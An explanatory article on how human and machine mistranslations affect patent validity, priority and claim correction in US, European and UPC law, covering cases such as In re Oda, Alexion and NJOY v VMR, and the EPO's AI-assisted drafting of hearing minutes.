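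Another machine translation, the UPC Court of Appeal's *Decision of the Court of Appeal of the Unified Patent Court* (2025), hosted by the law firm Bristows, has the same meaningless sentence. It gets "comprising" and "disposed on" right but makes other mistakes. For example, Viosys had asked that the company Expert Klein pay the costs of the counterclaim, but in this version Expert is to pay "only half" of them. A second system is therefore a poor check on the first, because both translations contain the most important error and the points on which they differ are ones a careful reader would catch anyway.

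Some of these errors spread. Osborne Clarke's *Seoul Viosys v expert e-Commerce & Anor* says that the court considered the use of "comprehensive" at the beginning of claim 1. The firm's summary of the companion case includes a warning that it is based on a machine translation, but this one does not.

### EP 1 397 304: "round" and "circular"

People can also get translation cases wrong without a machine. Hobbs (2026) writes in *The hidden cost of getting patent translations wrong* that Kone lost another patent, EP 1 397 304, after a translator rendered the Finnish word for "circular" as "round" and the European Patent Office ruled that the two were not equivalent. Hobbs works for RWS, which sells patent translations.

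Kone did lose the patent, but the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1287/10* (2013) gives other reasons. The office's opposition division, which hears challenges after grant, had revoked the patent because it didn't explain the invention well enough for others to carry it out. At the appeal hearing, Kone proposed a new claim with "thin, substantially round hoisting ropes". The board refused to consider it because "thin" was unclear. The description gave several overlapping ranges of rope diameter for lifts with nominal loads below or above 1000 kg, and the claim wasn't limited to either kind.

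The opponents argued that "round" is broader than "circular", but the board didn't rule on that. Both words came from Kone's own English claims, since an earlier version had "circular cross-section" and Kone replaced it. The decision doesn't mention a mistranslation, and it mentions Finland only as Kone's address and the country of the first filing. Claim 1 of Kone's related patent on lift ropes uses both "substantially circular" and "substantially round" for the same ropes.

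## In re Oda: correcting a mistranslation and keeping the priority date

Seoul Viosys couldn't prove that its first translation was wrong, but Ryohei Oda and three co-inventors proved a translation error in a 1971 US case. The US patent office still applies the test from that case.

The applicants had made three chemical compounds for use in dyes and copying paper. Their July 1963 US application was translated from Japanese, and the translator had written "nitrous acid" instead of "nitric acid". The names differ by one character in Japanese (亜硝酸 and 硝酸), but the acids behave differently. The translator had also translated "iron" as "ferrous oxide".

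The inventors' US attorney knew of the errors before the patent issued and tried to correct them in February 1966, after the examiner had allowed the application. The office refused the amendment, and the patent issued in April with the wrong acid in the recipe. The error put the patent at risk because a US patent has to explain how to make the invention. In August the inventors applied for a reissue, which lets an owner surrender a defective patent in exchange for a corrected one.

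A reissue may not contain new matter either. The examiner objected that "nitric" was new matter, since both acids can drive the reaction and a skilled reader wouldn't notice an error. The office's board of appeals agreed, but the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the forerunner of the Federal Circuit, ruled for the inventors in *Application of Ryohei Oda et al* (1971), better known as *In re Oda*.

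### What a chemist would notice

The recipe called for sulfuric acid mixed with "nitrous acid (specific gravity 1.45)". Specific gravity is density relative to water. The inventors submitted an affidavit from Dr Zisman, who had run the chemistry division of the US Naval Research Laboratory for ten years. He explained that nitrous acid in water can't have a specific gravity much above 1.023. The name and the number therefore couldn't both be right.

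The Patent Office argued that nobody could tell whether "nitrous" or the number was wrong. It added that people often get numbers wrong, and that "nitrous" occurred six times and the number only once. Judge Rich gave this little weight. A translator who has misread a word will naturally keep using the wrong one, so six occurrences are no better evidence than one.

The chemistry indicated that the mistake was in the acid's name. Concentrated nitric acid does have a specific gravity of about 1.45, and chemists normally mix it with sulfuric acid for this reaction. They avoid using nitrous acid with amines, the kind of compound in the recipe, and it is so unstable in water that they would generate it in the reaction vessel instead of pouring it in. A skilled chemist would therefore recognise both the error and the right word, so the correction added nothing new to the patent.

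The Japanese text played only a small part. The inventors hadn't filed a certified copy of it, and the court accepted an affidavit in which one of them stated that it said "nitric". This explained how the error had come about. The correction itself rested on the English text and on what chemists know. (Zisman's affidavit also has "nitric" in one crucial place where he meant "nitrous". The court mentioned this in a footnote, as an illustration of how human it is to err, and noted that nobody had been misled.)

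*Oda* is narrower than it may look because the correction left the claims unchanged. The remaining claims covered only the compounds, and the correction changed only the instructions for making them. The original patent also had three process claims that named nitrous acid, but the inventors had cancelled them, so the court never had to decide whether "nitrous" could be changed to "nitric" in a claim.

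Santos, Irving and Lewis (2022) point out in *The CCPA's Lasting Impact on U.S. Patent Law* that the decision remains binding. In 1971 patent owners could get a reissue only if the error was "without any deceptive intention", but Congress removed that condition in 2012.

### Alexion: twenty-two extra amino acids

European judges use a test with the same two parts. The leading case involves a protein sequence, but the test also expressly covers linguistic errors.

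Alexion owned a European patent on an antibody against a rare blood disease. The claim defined the antibody's heavy and light chains by their exact amino acid sequences. The light chain sequence had 236 amino acids, and according to Alexion the first 22 were there by mistake. They formed a signal peptide, a tag that cells normally cut off while making an antibody. Samsung Bioepis sold an antibody without the tag, so Alexion needed the court to read the claim as if those 22 amino acids weren't in it.

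The Hamburg division of the Unified Patent Court did read it that way, but it refused an injunction because it expected the European Patent Office to disagree and revoke the patent. On appeal, the court rejected Alexion's reading too. The *Final Order of the Court of Appeal of the Unified Patent Court* (2024) held that a court may correct a claim only if both the error and the precise correction are "sufficiently certain" to an average skilled person, who may use the claim, the description, the drawings and common general knowledge.

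Alexion failed on both parts. Its experts said that a skilled person who analysed the sequence would recognise the tag, but nobody had asked them why a skilled person would analyse it. Even a reader who spotted the tag might think that the patent claimed an unusual antibody, made by an unusual method. The experts also said that the longer antibody would "highly likely" not bind to its target, which leaves open that it might. And Alexion had told the European Patent Office that the longer version would bind, when it needed this to be true to get the patent granted.

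The length of the segment cut off was also uncertain. Signal peptides typically have 13 to 36 amino acids. A prediction program gave a 95.9% probability that this one ended after the 22nd amino acid, but the judges found that insufficient.

So the claim included the tag. According to Alexion's own evidence in the lawsuit, an antibody with the tag didn't work, so the patent was probably invalid because it didn't enable anyone to make a working drug. Alexion got no injunction in a dispute that the Hamburg judges had valued at €100 million. It asked for a rehearing and was turned down in June 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Alexion v Amgen & Alexion v Samsung Bioepis*.

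Rejecting a 95.9% probability seems very strict if the aim is to find out what the applicant meant. It makes more sense as a way to protect competitors, who would otherwise have to work out the probable intention behind every odd passage.

### Canatex: "second" for "first"

Canatex owned a US patent on a tool for oil and gas wells. The tool has two parts, which the operator can separate if the lower one gets stuck. In the claim, the first part has a "connection profile", which the second part grips. Later in the claim, the grip opens "to release the connection profile of the second part", but the second part has no connection profile.

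The same slip occurred in all three independent claims, in the abstract and twice in the description. A Texas trial judge inferred from this repetition that the wording was deliberate, and held the claims invalid for indefiniteness. The judge also faulted Canatex for not asking the patent office for a correction. Canatex then asked for one, and in March 2025 the office refused, saying only that the change would alter the scope of the claims.

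Canatex won its appeal to the Federal Circuit in November 2025. *Canatex Completion Solutions, Inc. v. Wellmatics, LLC* (2025) allows a correction only if the error is evident from the patent itself, the correction is not open to reasonable debate, and the prosecution record does not suggest a different reading. One sentence in the patent's description mentions "connection profile 16 of second part 14", but the drawings and another sentence assign number 16 to the first part. Judge Taranto concluded that a skilled reader would see the mistake and that only "first" made sense.

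A court's correction is also worth more to a patent owner than the patent office's, because the court decides what the claim has meant all along, so the owner can sue over past infringement. A certificate of correction from the office applies only to events after it is issued, as Crowell & Moring's *From 'Second' to 'First'* (2025) explains.

Crowell & Moring contrast the case with *Chef America* (2004), where a claim required heating dough "to" a temperature that would have ruined it. The applicant had presumably meant "at", which would refer to the oven's temperature. But the prosecution record indicated that the applicant had chosen "to" on purpose, and the court refused to change it.

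### Errors that make sense

In both Oda and Canatex, a detail in the text conflicted with the wrong word. The Oda text gave a density impossible for nitrous acid, and the Canatex text included a part number that belonged elsewhere. Without such a conflict, a skilled reader has no reason to suspect an error.

This is a problem for users of machine translation because its mistakes often read well. "Holes" for "pores" makes sense in a claim about a filter, for example. The more natural the wrong word looks, the less likely a court is to correct it. Software may even remove the inconsistency that could reveal a mistake, much as DeepL did with the ungrammatical singular in the Viosys ruling. If a model had changed the density in Oda's recipe to suit nitrous acid, the inventors would probably have lost.

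*Oda* and *Canatex* are some comfort to an applicant whose glossary has repeated one error throughout the text, because the judges in both cases refused to treat repetition as proof of intent. But IBSA used "half-liquid" just as consistently, and that didn't help its case.

### Whether the translation came before or after filing

If an applicant translates first and files the translation as a new application, as Oda and IBSA did, the translation is the application and the original is a separate document, usually the priority document. If the applicant files in the original language and translates afterwards, as Viosys did, the original remains the application, and the translation can be checked against it.

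The US manual for examiners makes the same distinction. An applicant who files in a foreign language at the US patent office (USPTO) may use that text to correct the English translation, but one who files in English has to pass the *Oda* test.

The table covers applications filed in the original language, including PCT applications. The Japanese and Chinese entries follow those countries' patent statutes and regulations.

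| | Text that decides | When the applicant can correct | After grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign-language application as filed | While the application is pending | By reissue; broader claims only if the owner applies within two years of grant |
| European Patent Office | Foreign-language application as filed | Throughout the proceedings | In opposition too, but only if the patent doesn't become broader |
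| PCT, before the national phase | International application as filed | Within 26 months of the priority date, for obvious mistakes | No PCT patent exists; countries may cut a national patent back to the original text |
| Japan | Foreign-language original | Whenever amendments are open, by a special filing for mistranslations | By a correction trial, if the claims don't become broader or substantially different |
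| China | PCT application as filed | Before preparations for publication are complete, within three months of the notice that examination has begun, or when the office asks | The original limits a translation that is too broad; one that is too narrow stands |

The PCT entry concerns mistakes in the international application itself. WIPO's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* contain the familiar two-part test. It must be obvious that something else was intended and that only the proposed correction could have been intended. The office may not consult the priority document when deciding whether to allow a correction to the description, claims or drawings. A wrong chemical formula generally cannot be corrected unless the right one is common knowledge.

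In Europe, an owner can lose a patent over a mistranslation that wasn't corrected before grant. The 2026 qualifying examination for European patent attorneys included a question about a PCT application in Japanese for a "product made of metal". The English translation used "iron" throughout, though the word appeared nowhere in the original. The patent was granted with "iron", and a competitor opposed it. According to the exam tutors' *Provisional answers to D1 and M2 2026* (2026), the patent will be revoked. "Iron" has to come out because it is added matter. Changing it to "metal" would match the Japanese, but it would also broaden the granted patent, which the European Patent Convention forbids.

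The applicant could have replaced the word as late as the day before grant. The opposite error would also have been much less serious. If the Japanese had said "iron" and the English "metal", the owner could have narrowed the claim to iron even in opposition. Translations that are too narrow are therefore the most dangerous for patent owners in Europe, but an examiner has less reason to object to a claim that reads "iron" than to one that reads "metal".

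A translator can also err by correcting a mistake in the original. Suppose a PCT application says "milli-" in one place and "micro-" everywhere else. A question-and-answer article on Japanese practice, published on Mondaq, says applicants should translate the mistake as it stands and then file an amendment, rather than correct the prefix in the translation. A language model may well correct it without telling anyone, which would make the text technically better but the translation inaccurate.

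### The same invention

If the translation becomes a new application, the applicant can also lose the priority date because of an error. In Europe the later application has to concern "the same invention" as the earlier one. In opinion G 2/98, issued in 2001, the European Patent Office's highest board held that a claim gets the earlier date only if the earlier application discloses its subject matter "directly and unambiguously", the strict test for added matter that Viosys failed. The opinion ended the more lenient approach some earlier decisions had taken to extra features that didn't affect how the invention worked.

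US law is similar in this respect. The USPTO requires the earlier application to support every limitation in the claim, whether expressly, implicitly or inherently. Its manual cites *In re Gosteli* (1989), in which a foreign application disclosed only two of the compounds covered by the broader US claims, so those claims didn't get the foreign filing date.

The USPTO doesn't normally check whether an applicant is entitled to priority, according to its *Certified Copy of Foreign Application*. It requires an English translation of the priority document only in certain disputes over who invented first or who took the invention from whom, when the applicant needs the date to overcome an earlier reference, or when the examiner specifically asks for one. The rule requires a statement that the translation is accurate, according to the eCFR's *Claim for foreign priority* (a continuously updated but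 unofficial online version). A priority argument based on a foreign text fails at the outset in disputes between applicants unless a certified translation is on file, according to the USPTO's *Translation of Foreign Benefit Application*.

The European Patent Office (EPO) asks for a translation if the validity of the priority date matters to patentability, according to its *Translation of the previous application*. This is typically because someone has found a document from the months between the two filings. The EPO's *Copy of the search results for the priority or priorities* states that an applicant who replies late loses the priority date, and the documents in between become prior art. For PCT applications, the treaty's regulations let other offices, including those of Japan and China, ask for a translation on much the same grounds.

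Instead of a translation of the earlier application, the EPO accepts a declaration that the European application is a complete translation of it. This saves money but leaves the examiner without a fresh translation to compare with the application. If the applicant declares that a faulty machine translation is complete, the examiner sees only the faulty text, and the error may stay hidden until an opponent has the original translated.

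### Why the priority document cannot repair the text

The USPTO forbids applicants to rely on the priority document to correct an error, whatever language it is written in. This seems odd, because the office often has a certified copy on file that shows exactly what the inventors wrote. But an applicant who claims priority is only asking for an earlier date for whatever the two applications have in common. The claim doesn't add the rest of the earlier text to the later application.

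The applicant can easily avoid this problem by stating in the US application that it incorporates the Japanese application by reference. The Japanese text then counts as part of the US application, so a correction based on it isn't new matter. The statement has to be there on the filing date, because adding it later would itself add new matter.

Omissions are easier to fix than wrong words. If part of the description or drawings is accidentally left out of a US application filed since September 2004, a priority claim that was present on the filing date counts as incorporating that part by reference. The European Patent Office also lets applicants restore missing parts that the priority application completely contains. They must supply a translation of those parts or declare that the late text is an exact translation, according to the EPO's *Translation of the priority application*. A paragraph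 that the software dropped may therefore be recoverable, but a wrong number in a paragraph it kept is not.

### A lost decimal point

Decided cases in which a priority date depended on a mistranslation are hard to find, perhaps because the problem is noticed only if something relevant became public between the two filings and someone then rereads the original. The following case is invented.

On 3 March 2025 the Osaka engineer's company files a Japanese application for a bottle whose filter has pores of 0.5 to 1.5 micrometres. In August a rival publishes a paper about a bottle with the same features but 5-micrometre pores. The company has its application translated from a scanned copy, and the software misses a decimal point, so the English version gives the range as "0.5 to 15 micrometres" throughout. The company files this version directly at the European Patent Office on 2 March 2026 and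 claims priority.

With the right number, the claim would have kept its 2025 date, and the August paper would have been too late to count against it. With the wrong one, the office divides the claim in two, following its decision G 1/15 on partial priority:

- 0.5 to 1.5 micrometres: in the Japanese text, so the date is 3 March 2025
- above 1.5 and up to 15 micrometres: not in the Japanese text, so the date is 2 March 2026

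The paper is prior art for the second part of the claim, and its 5-micrometre pores fall within that part. This invalidates the whole claim, so the company loses the first part too. A talk by the company's own engineer would have had the same effect, because European law has no general grace period for inventors' own publications.

The company will want to change 15 back to 1.5, but filters with 15-micrometre pores are ordinary, so a skilled reader wouldn't suspect an error, and the priority document can't be used to prove one. Narrowing the claimed range to 0.5 to 1.5 micrometres also fails, because 1.5 appears nowhere in the English text and would be added matter.

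The company could try to carve out the rival's bottle by claiming all pore sizes except 5 micrometres. If the application doesn't mention that exception, the European Patent Office allows it against an earlier application that was still unpublished on the relevant date, or against a document that matches the claim by accident. It doesn't allow it against an ordinary paper on the same kind of bottle.

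If both versions describe a tested filter with 1.2-micrometre pores, the company could probably still claim that filter. The claim might have to include the other details of the test, just as Kone couldn't claim the strength of its lift ropes without the wire thickness. US law may be a little more generous. In *In re Wertheim* (1976), the application disclosed a range of 25% to 60% and examples at 36% and 50%, and the court accepted a claim to "between 35% and 60%". On that approach, the company might be able to claim 0.5 to 1.2 micrometres. But in *In re Lukach* (1971), a general disclosure and one example inside the claimed range weren't enough to secure the earlier date.

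The company could have avoided all this by filing a PCT application in Japanese. The English text would then have been only a translation, and the company could have restored the decimal point at the European Patent Office even after grant, because the correction makes the claim narrower.

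## The unitary patent: translations with and without legal effect

The hypothetical bottle company lost its patent because the faulty English text was itself the application. After grant, the same kind of error may be harmless, because some translations of a granted patent have no legal effect. In Europe, whether a translation has legal effect depends on how the owner brings the patent into force after the EPO grants it.

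Traditionally, the owner validates a European patent country by country, which results in a bundle of national patents. Since 1 June 2023, the owner can instead ask the EPO for a unitary patent, which covers 18 EU countries. Uptake reached 28.7% in 2025, according to the EPO's *Select Committee commends strong Unitary Patent uptake and SME engagement* (2026). Owners can also combine the two, for example with a unitary patent for the 18 countries and a national one for Spain, which has not joined the unitary system.

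### One authentic text

The EPO handles each application in one of three languages, English, French or German, called the language of the proceedings. It publishes the granted patent in that language, with the claims translated into the other two. Under Article 70 of the European Patent Convention, the text in the language of the proceedings is the authentic one, so courts interpret that text rather than a translation.

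This mattered in the UPC Court of First Instance's *Seoul v Laser* (2025), another lawsuit by Seoul Viosys. The French wording didn't limit the claim, although it could suggest an electrode dedicated to one kind of electrical contact. It was only a translation of the English "contact electrode", which a translator could equally have rendered as "electrode in contact". The UPC Court of Appeal (2026) likewise listed the decisive role of the language of the proceedings among the keywords of a May ruling on claim interpretation.

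*Council Regulation (EU) No 1260/2012* (Council of the European Union, 2012) sets the translation rules for unitary patents. In principle, the owner needs no translation beyond what the EPO publishes. But during a transitional period, the owner must file one full translation with the request for unitary effect. It must be in English if the patent is in French or German, and in any other official EU language if the patent is in English. The EPO publishes this translation for information only, and it has no legal effect.

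According to the regulation's preamble, owners shouldn't use automated means for this translation, partly because the EPO was to train its own translation software on the results. The articles don't repeat the ban or make anyone responsible for checking. Owners therefore have little reason to pay for a careful translation that no court will rely on. If they file machine output instead, the EPO may end up training its software on machine translations.

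In a dispute, the alleged infringer can demand another full translation, into an official language of the country where the infringement allegedly happened or where the infringer is based. The court can also demand one in its working language. The owner pays for both, and the preamble again rules out automated translation. If the owner claims damages, the court must consider that the infringer may not have known it was infringing before it received the translation, particularly if the infringer is a small firm, an individual, a university or a non-profit.

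### National validation

Under Article 65 of the Convention, a country may require the owner to file a translation in its language, normally within three months of grant. If the owner doesn't, the country may treat the patent as void from the start. Many countries have given up all or part of this requirement under the London Agreement, in force since 2008. France and Germany require no translation, and Sweden requires only the claims in Swedish if the description is in English. Spain and Poland still require a translation of the whole patent.

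Article 70 also lets a country treat its own-language translation as authentic if that translation gives narrower protection than the original. Spain does this. The rule protects local businesses that rely on the text they can read. If the translation is broader, the original applies, so the owner never gains from a mistake. Courts must also use the original when deciding whether to revoke the patent.

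### One error under both systems

Suppose the EPO grants the bottle patent in English, with "a filter attached to the lid" in claim 1. The company orders a Spanish translation. The software renders "attached" as *pegado*, which usually means glued, and the post-editor misses the error. The company sends the same Spanish file to the EPO with its request for unitary effect and to the Spanish patent office for national validation. A rival from Valencia then sells a bottle whose filter screws into the lid, both in Spain and in Lyon.

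In Lyon the company relies on its unitary patent. The judges read the English claim, find that "attached" covers a screwed-in filter, and order the rival to stop. The Spanish text can at most reduce the damages. The preamble lists the transitional translation among the circumstances a court should consider, and the rival can argue that it read the Spanish claim and believed in good faith that its bottle did not infringe.

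In Valencia the Spanish text prevails because it is narrower, and the company loses because the rival's filter is screwed in rather than glued. The company can file a corrected translation, but the Convention allows countries to protect anyone who started using the invention in good faith under the earlier translation. Spain does so, so the rival can probably keep selling its bottle there without paying.

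If the rival produces the 2009 catalogue with the screw-in filter, the company can't rely on the narrower word *pegado* to defend the patent's validity, even though that word limits the claim when the company sues for infringement. A Spanish court decides validity from the English text, where "attached" covers the screw-in filter.

### When software is to take over

The Council of the European Union expected machine translation to make the transitional translation unnecessary. An expert committee is to evaluate the software in June 2029, six years after the transitional period began, and every two years after that. The European Commission reports on the results and may propose ending the period. Unless it is ended early, it lapses after 12 years, on 1 June 2035.

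The committee has to judge whether "high quality machine translations" of patent applications and granted patents are available in all 24 official EU languages. The regulation doesn't define "high quality" or set a maximum error rate. It also leaves open whether a translation has to be good enough for finding a relevant patent or for deciding whether a product infringes it, which is a much harder test. The regulation calls the committee independent, but its members are to come from user organisations and from the EPO, which develops the software.

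A bad evaluation result also can't prolong the transitional period. The requirement would end even if the software still produced poor Maltese translations in 2035.

The software is Patent Translate, which the EPO has offered free online since 2012. WIPO and the Japan Patent Office have similar public tools. In *Operation of the Unitary Patent system* (2025), the EPO promised to support the expert committee "in due time" and argued that experience should by now have largely allayed early fears about relying on machine translation. It cited frequent updates, coverage of every official EU language and massive daily use. These facts show that people find the tool useful, but measuring how often it mistranslates a claim requires tests such as PatentAgentBench.

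The EPO wrote this for a Commission report on the unitary patent as a whole, which is separate from the translation evaluation. According to the EPO, that report was originally due by June 2026. The Commission held a workshop in February to prepare it (Bristows, 2026), and in March was aiming for the end of the year (EPO, *Communiqués*, 2026). As of late 2026, the formal evaluation of machine translation is still more than two years away.

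### Whether to end human translation

Cost is the obvious argument for ending it. The EPO estimates that a unitary patent costs €7,388 up to its tenth year, compared with €10,767 for a European patent validated and maintained in four countries. The official fees are nearly the same, and more than 90% of the saving comes from external costs, presumably mostly for translators and attorneys.

The argument from access seems stronger to anyone who has to read these patents. The transitional translation is in one language, which the owner picks, and a Spanish text does not help a Finnish manufacturer. Patent Translate gives that manufacturer some Finnish version of every patent for free.

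The case against is about legal certainty. *Opting in, validating out* (Moreira, 2026), a sponsored article by a patent firm, reports that national validations are falling in Portugal while Portuguese owners take up unitary patents. National validation there requires a Portuguese text, so as unitary patents replace it, Portuguese firms have to respect more patents that they can read only in a foreign language or in a machine translation. If the machine translation is wrong, the firm bears the risk that the owner would have borne under the national rule.

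Checking a machine translation also costs money. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal, December 1, 2025, appeal against an order*, a case note on a dispute over the language of a lawsuit, points out that a defendant has to check and correct machine translations under strict deadlines. An owner pays for a human translation once, whereas every firm concerned about the patent has to pay for its own check. The problem is probably worst in languages such as Maltese and Estonian, which have less text to train the software on.

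The system does more for applicants who write in these languages than for people who read them. Small firms, universities and some other applicants based anywhere in the EU can get €500 towards translation if they first filed in an EU language other than English, French or German. By mid-2025 the EPO had granted 1,924 of these payments and registered 59,425 unitary patents.

Spain took its objections to the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2015. The judges accepted that the regulation treats languages unequally but considered this proportionate to the aim of making patent protection cheaper and simpler.

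Ending the transitional translation would probably change little for a small firm in Portugal or Estonia. The translation is rarely in the firm's language, and it doesn't bind the patent owner even when it is. The firm already lost the national translation, which did bind the owner, when the owner chose the unitary route for that patent. The firm keeps the right to a human translation in a dispute, but by then the owner has already accused it of infringement.

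Better software may even weaken their position in one respect, because the easier it becomes to read a patent in Estonian, the harder it will be for an Estonian firm to argue that it had no reasonable grounds for knowing that it was infringing.

### Machine translations as evidence against a patent

Prior art counts whatever language it is in, and an error in the machine translation that an examiner reads can harm the applicant or its competitors. If the software adds a feature that the original document lacks, the examiner may refuse a patentable claim, and the applicant has a strong incentive to find the mistake. If it omits a feature, the examiner may grant an unpatentable claim, and perhaps nobody notices until a competitor has the original translated.

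The EPO's examination guidelines allow examiners to rely on a machine translation, which they should send to the applicant. Bad grammar doesn't disqualify the translation if its meaning is clear. An applicant who objects has to show what is wrong with that particular translation, for instance by submitting a better translation of the important passages, and can't just say that machine translations are untrustworthy. The examiner then has to take this evidence into account.

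US practice leads to much the same result. The manual for examiners requires a translation of any foreign-language document a rejection relies on, so that the record shows exactly which facts the examiner is using. The examiner has to make the initial case for rejection. If the translated passage supports it, the applicant has to respond with evidence, and an attorney's assertion that the software is unreliable isn't evidence. A competitor who challenges a granted patent before the US office's trial board faces a stricter rule and must file an affidavit that the translation is accurate, so raw machine output isn't enough.

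These rules seem reasonable for examination because the original document remains the evidence, the applicant can usually afford to have one paragraph checked, and a correction is still possible while the application is pending. Seoul Viosys similarly had to prove that its own filed translation was wrong. But Viosys had chosen its translator, while an applicant has no control over the software an examiner uses.

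### The Korean document in NJOY v. VMR

In court, an objection to a translation can also come too late. VMR Products owned EP 3 456 214, a patent on an electronic cigarette whose shell has a window through which the user can see part of the cartridge chamber. Its competitor NJOY asked the Unified Patent Court to revoke the patent as obvious.

NJOY relied on a US application called Pan, which disclosed every feature of the claim except the window. It also submitted Lee, a Korean application published in July 2012, and an English translation of it. Lee describes an electronic cigarette with a window for checking the level in the cartridge. The Paris judges found "explicit guidance" in Lee and revoked the patent in November 2024, according to IPPT's *2024 UPC November* (2024).

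On appeal, VMR asked the court to reject NJOY's whole translation, which it hadn't asked the Paris judges to do. It argued that the translation of paragraph 5 was incorrect, or at best inaccurate. It also submitted two new translations and a machine translation. *VMR Products vs. Njoy Netherlands*, GreyB's list of the filings, describes the two new translations as certified.

The UPC Court of Appeal (2025) disregarded all three in its decision of 29 December 2025 (UPC_CoA_71/2025). Lee had been important from the start, so VMR should have checked the translation early and submitted its own version to the Paris judges. The court noted that VMR had objected only after seeing how those judges understood Lee.

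The court also said it would have given NJOY's translation less weight as evidence, or none, if VMR had substantiated a mistake in it. Even then, it would not have excluded the translation.

Better translations wouldn't have saved the patent. The appeal judges held that, given Pan and general knowledge, adding a window was a routine step for anyone who wanted to see the cartridge. They cited Lee only to confirm that a window was suitable for an electronic cigarette, and they relied on paragraphs 10 and 31 for that, not the disputed paragraph 5.

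The decision doesn't settle how far a court may trust a machine translation, since the only one it mentions is an exhibit that VMR itself filed late. Its practical effect is on timing. In *Court Of Appeal, December 29, 2025, Decision On Revocation Action, UPC_CoA_71/2025*, Galler (2026), whose firm had represented VMR, lists the need to check translations early as the first lesson of the case.

A patent owner who receives an opponent's translation of a Korean document can run the original through a free machine translation tool the same day and pay a translator to examine the paragraphs where the two versions differ. For the few paragraphs that may decide the case, the owner should have the translator read the Korean even if the versions agree, because both may contain the same mistake.

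## The European Patent Office's machine-transcribed hearings

The EPO now uses AI to draft the official minutes of its hearings from a recording that the parties never receive, so they can't check the minutes against it. VMR objected to NJOY's translation too late, but it did have the Korean original to compare it with.

The EPO calls these hearings oral proceedings. Most take place before an examining division, which decides whether to grant a patent, or an opposition division. They normally run on Zoom, according to the EPO's guide for parties, *Oral proceedings*.

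### From recording to minutes

The EPO's *Use of AI to support minute-taking in examination and opposition oral proceedings* describes the process:

1. The videoconference software records the audio of the whole hearing.
2. An AI tool turns the recording into a transcript.
3. Shortly after the hearing, the second member of the division runs the transcript through another AI tool, which produces draft minutes.
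4. The second member revises the draft and the division finalises it.
5. The EPO sends the minutes to the parties and deletes the recording and the transcript.

The EPO tells the parties about the recording in advance but doesn't need their consent. The EPO's *Can I make my own recording of oral proceedings?* states that the parties may not record the hearing themselves. Outside contractors who supply the tools may see personal data from the hearing, according to the EPO's *Data protection statement on the processing of personal data*.

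A pilot began in May 2025 with selected divisions and covered about 150 hearings. In January 2026, Milton's *EPO to use AI to prepare minutes* reported that the office would extend the practice to all examination and opposition hearings. In April, the *Decision of the President of the European Patent Office* (2026) added the division that handles unitary patents. The boards of appeal have separate rules.

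The EPO reports that divisions in the pilot saw "significant improvements in the consistency, structure and language of minutes", that parties welcomed this, and that minute-takers had more time to focus on the discussion. It gives no error rate for the transcripts or the drafts, although well-structured minutes can still record the wrong request. It also makes no comparison with minutes that examiners wrote unaided.

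The pilot's 150 hearings were too few to establish how often serious errors occur. Even if a careful audit had found none, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 2% of hearings. The EPO has deleted the recordings, so those hearings can no longer be audited.

### What the minutes decide

The minutes are a summary that, under the EPO's examination guidelines, should include the essentials of the hearing and the parties' relevant statements, such as new requests, withdrawals and surrenders of rights. According to one decision in the EPO's *Content of minutes*, an essential function of the minutes is to inform the board that hears an appeal. According to another, the minutes should carefully record a party's concession of an important fact.

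Requests matter most because they can determine whether a patent owner may appeal. An owner usually defends several versions of the claims in order of preference: a main request, then "auxiliary" requests as fallbacks. An owner who gets less than it asked for can appeal, but one who withdraws the main request and wins on a fallback can't, because it got everything it asked for.

The EPO's *Proceedings before the Boards of Appeal* (2020) summarises T 611/15, in which the opposition division had upheld the patent on the eighth auxiliary request. The owner said that it had withdrawn only the auxiliary requests filed before the hearing, but the minutes recorded that it had withdrawn all its other requests. Because the owner hadn't asked for a correction, the board took the minutes as accurate and held that the opposition division's decision had not adversely affected the owner.

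In T 2301/12, reproduced by the blog Just Patent Law (2018), the board concluded from one verb in the minutes that the patent owner had withdrawn its original main request. The minutes recorded that the owner had filed new requests "to replace" the old ones. The board let the owner bring the original request back only because the division had been wrong to exclude it. People wrote those minutes, but a language model condensing "we'd like to file this one now" could easily choose "replace" too.

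The minutes can also matter outside the EPO. Alexion told the office that its longer antibody would bind, and that statement counted against it at the Unified Patent Court. An opponent can look for similar statements in the minutes of a hearing.

### A misheard "not"

Suppose a rival opposes the bottle patent and relies on the 2009 catalogue. The company's main request keeps "a filter attached to the lid". Its auxiliary request 1 has "a filter glued to the lid", which the application also discloses. The chair indicates that the main request is not new. The company's practitioner disagrees about what the catalogue shows and says, "We are not withdrawing the main request, and we would like to turn to auxiliary request 1."

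The software transcribes "not" as "now". The second tool shortens the sentence to "The proprietor withdrew the main request and continued with auxiliary request 1." This sentence is clear and grammatical and no longer contains the doubtful word, so an examiner who revises the draft without checking the transcript has no reason to suspect an error.

The division upholds the patent with "glued". The company wants to appeal because the rival's filter screws into the lid, so only "attached" covers it. But according to the minutes, the company got what it asked for, so it is in the same position as the owner in T 611/15.

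Two requirements should normally catch this error. The minutes must list the parties' final requests, and a list that still includes the main request would contradict the sentence about withdrawal. The written decision must also give reasons for rejecting any request that is still pending. The error is most likely to survive if an examiner uses the faulty draft to write both the minutes and the decision.

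### Checking minutes against a deleted recording

The company can ask the division for a correction and propose new wording. The division then either corrects the minutes or explains why it won't, and the company can't appeal against that explanation separately, according to the EPO's *Request for correction of minutes*.

The recording would quickly show whether the minutes are wrong, but the EPO deletes it as soon as it issues the minutes, before the company can read them and notice the error. The EPO's *I would like to request a correction of the minutes* acknowledges that nobody can therefore use the recording to assess a request for correction.

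The EPO's *Notice of the European Patent Office dated 7 April 2025* (2025) states that the division remains entirely responsible for the content of the minutes and will treat correction requests as before. (Parties are likewise responsible for whatever AI writes into their own submissions.) The members of the division were also at the hearing, and before the pilot they wrote minutes of ordinary hearings without any recording. A party therefore has no less evidence than before. The minutes may well be more accurate, since a transcript can include what a tired examiner failed to write down.

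How well this reply works depends on the examiners' notes. In *T 1213/19* (2023), before the EPO Boards of Appeal, the patent owner DWS objected to minutes stating that it had "acknowledged" that one of its requests was obsolete, saying it had merely taken note of the board's view. The board refused the correction because its members remembered the hearing differently, and for other disputed passages it also relied on their written notes. It added that parties should check the minutes immediately, whereas DWS had waited four months.

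That hearing took place in 2022, before the AI system existed. If minute-takers now have more time to focus on the discussion, they are presumably writing less. Their memory may then be the only independent evidence of what was said, and they will have refreshed it by editing the AI draft. The guidelines also say the division should read out a crucial statement before the decision if there is any doubt about it. This works only if someone wrote the statement down during the hearing, because the AI draft doesn't exist until afterwards.

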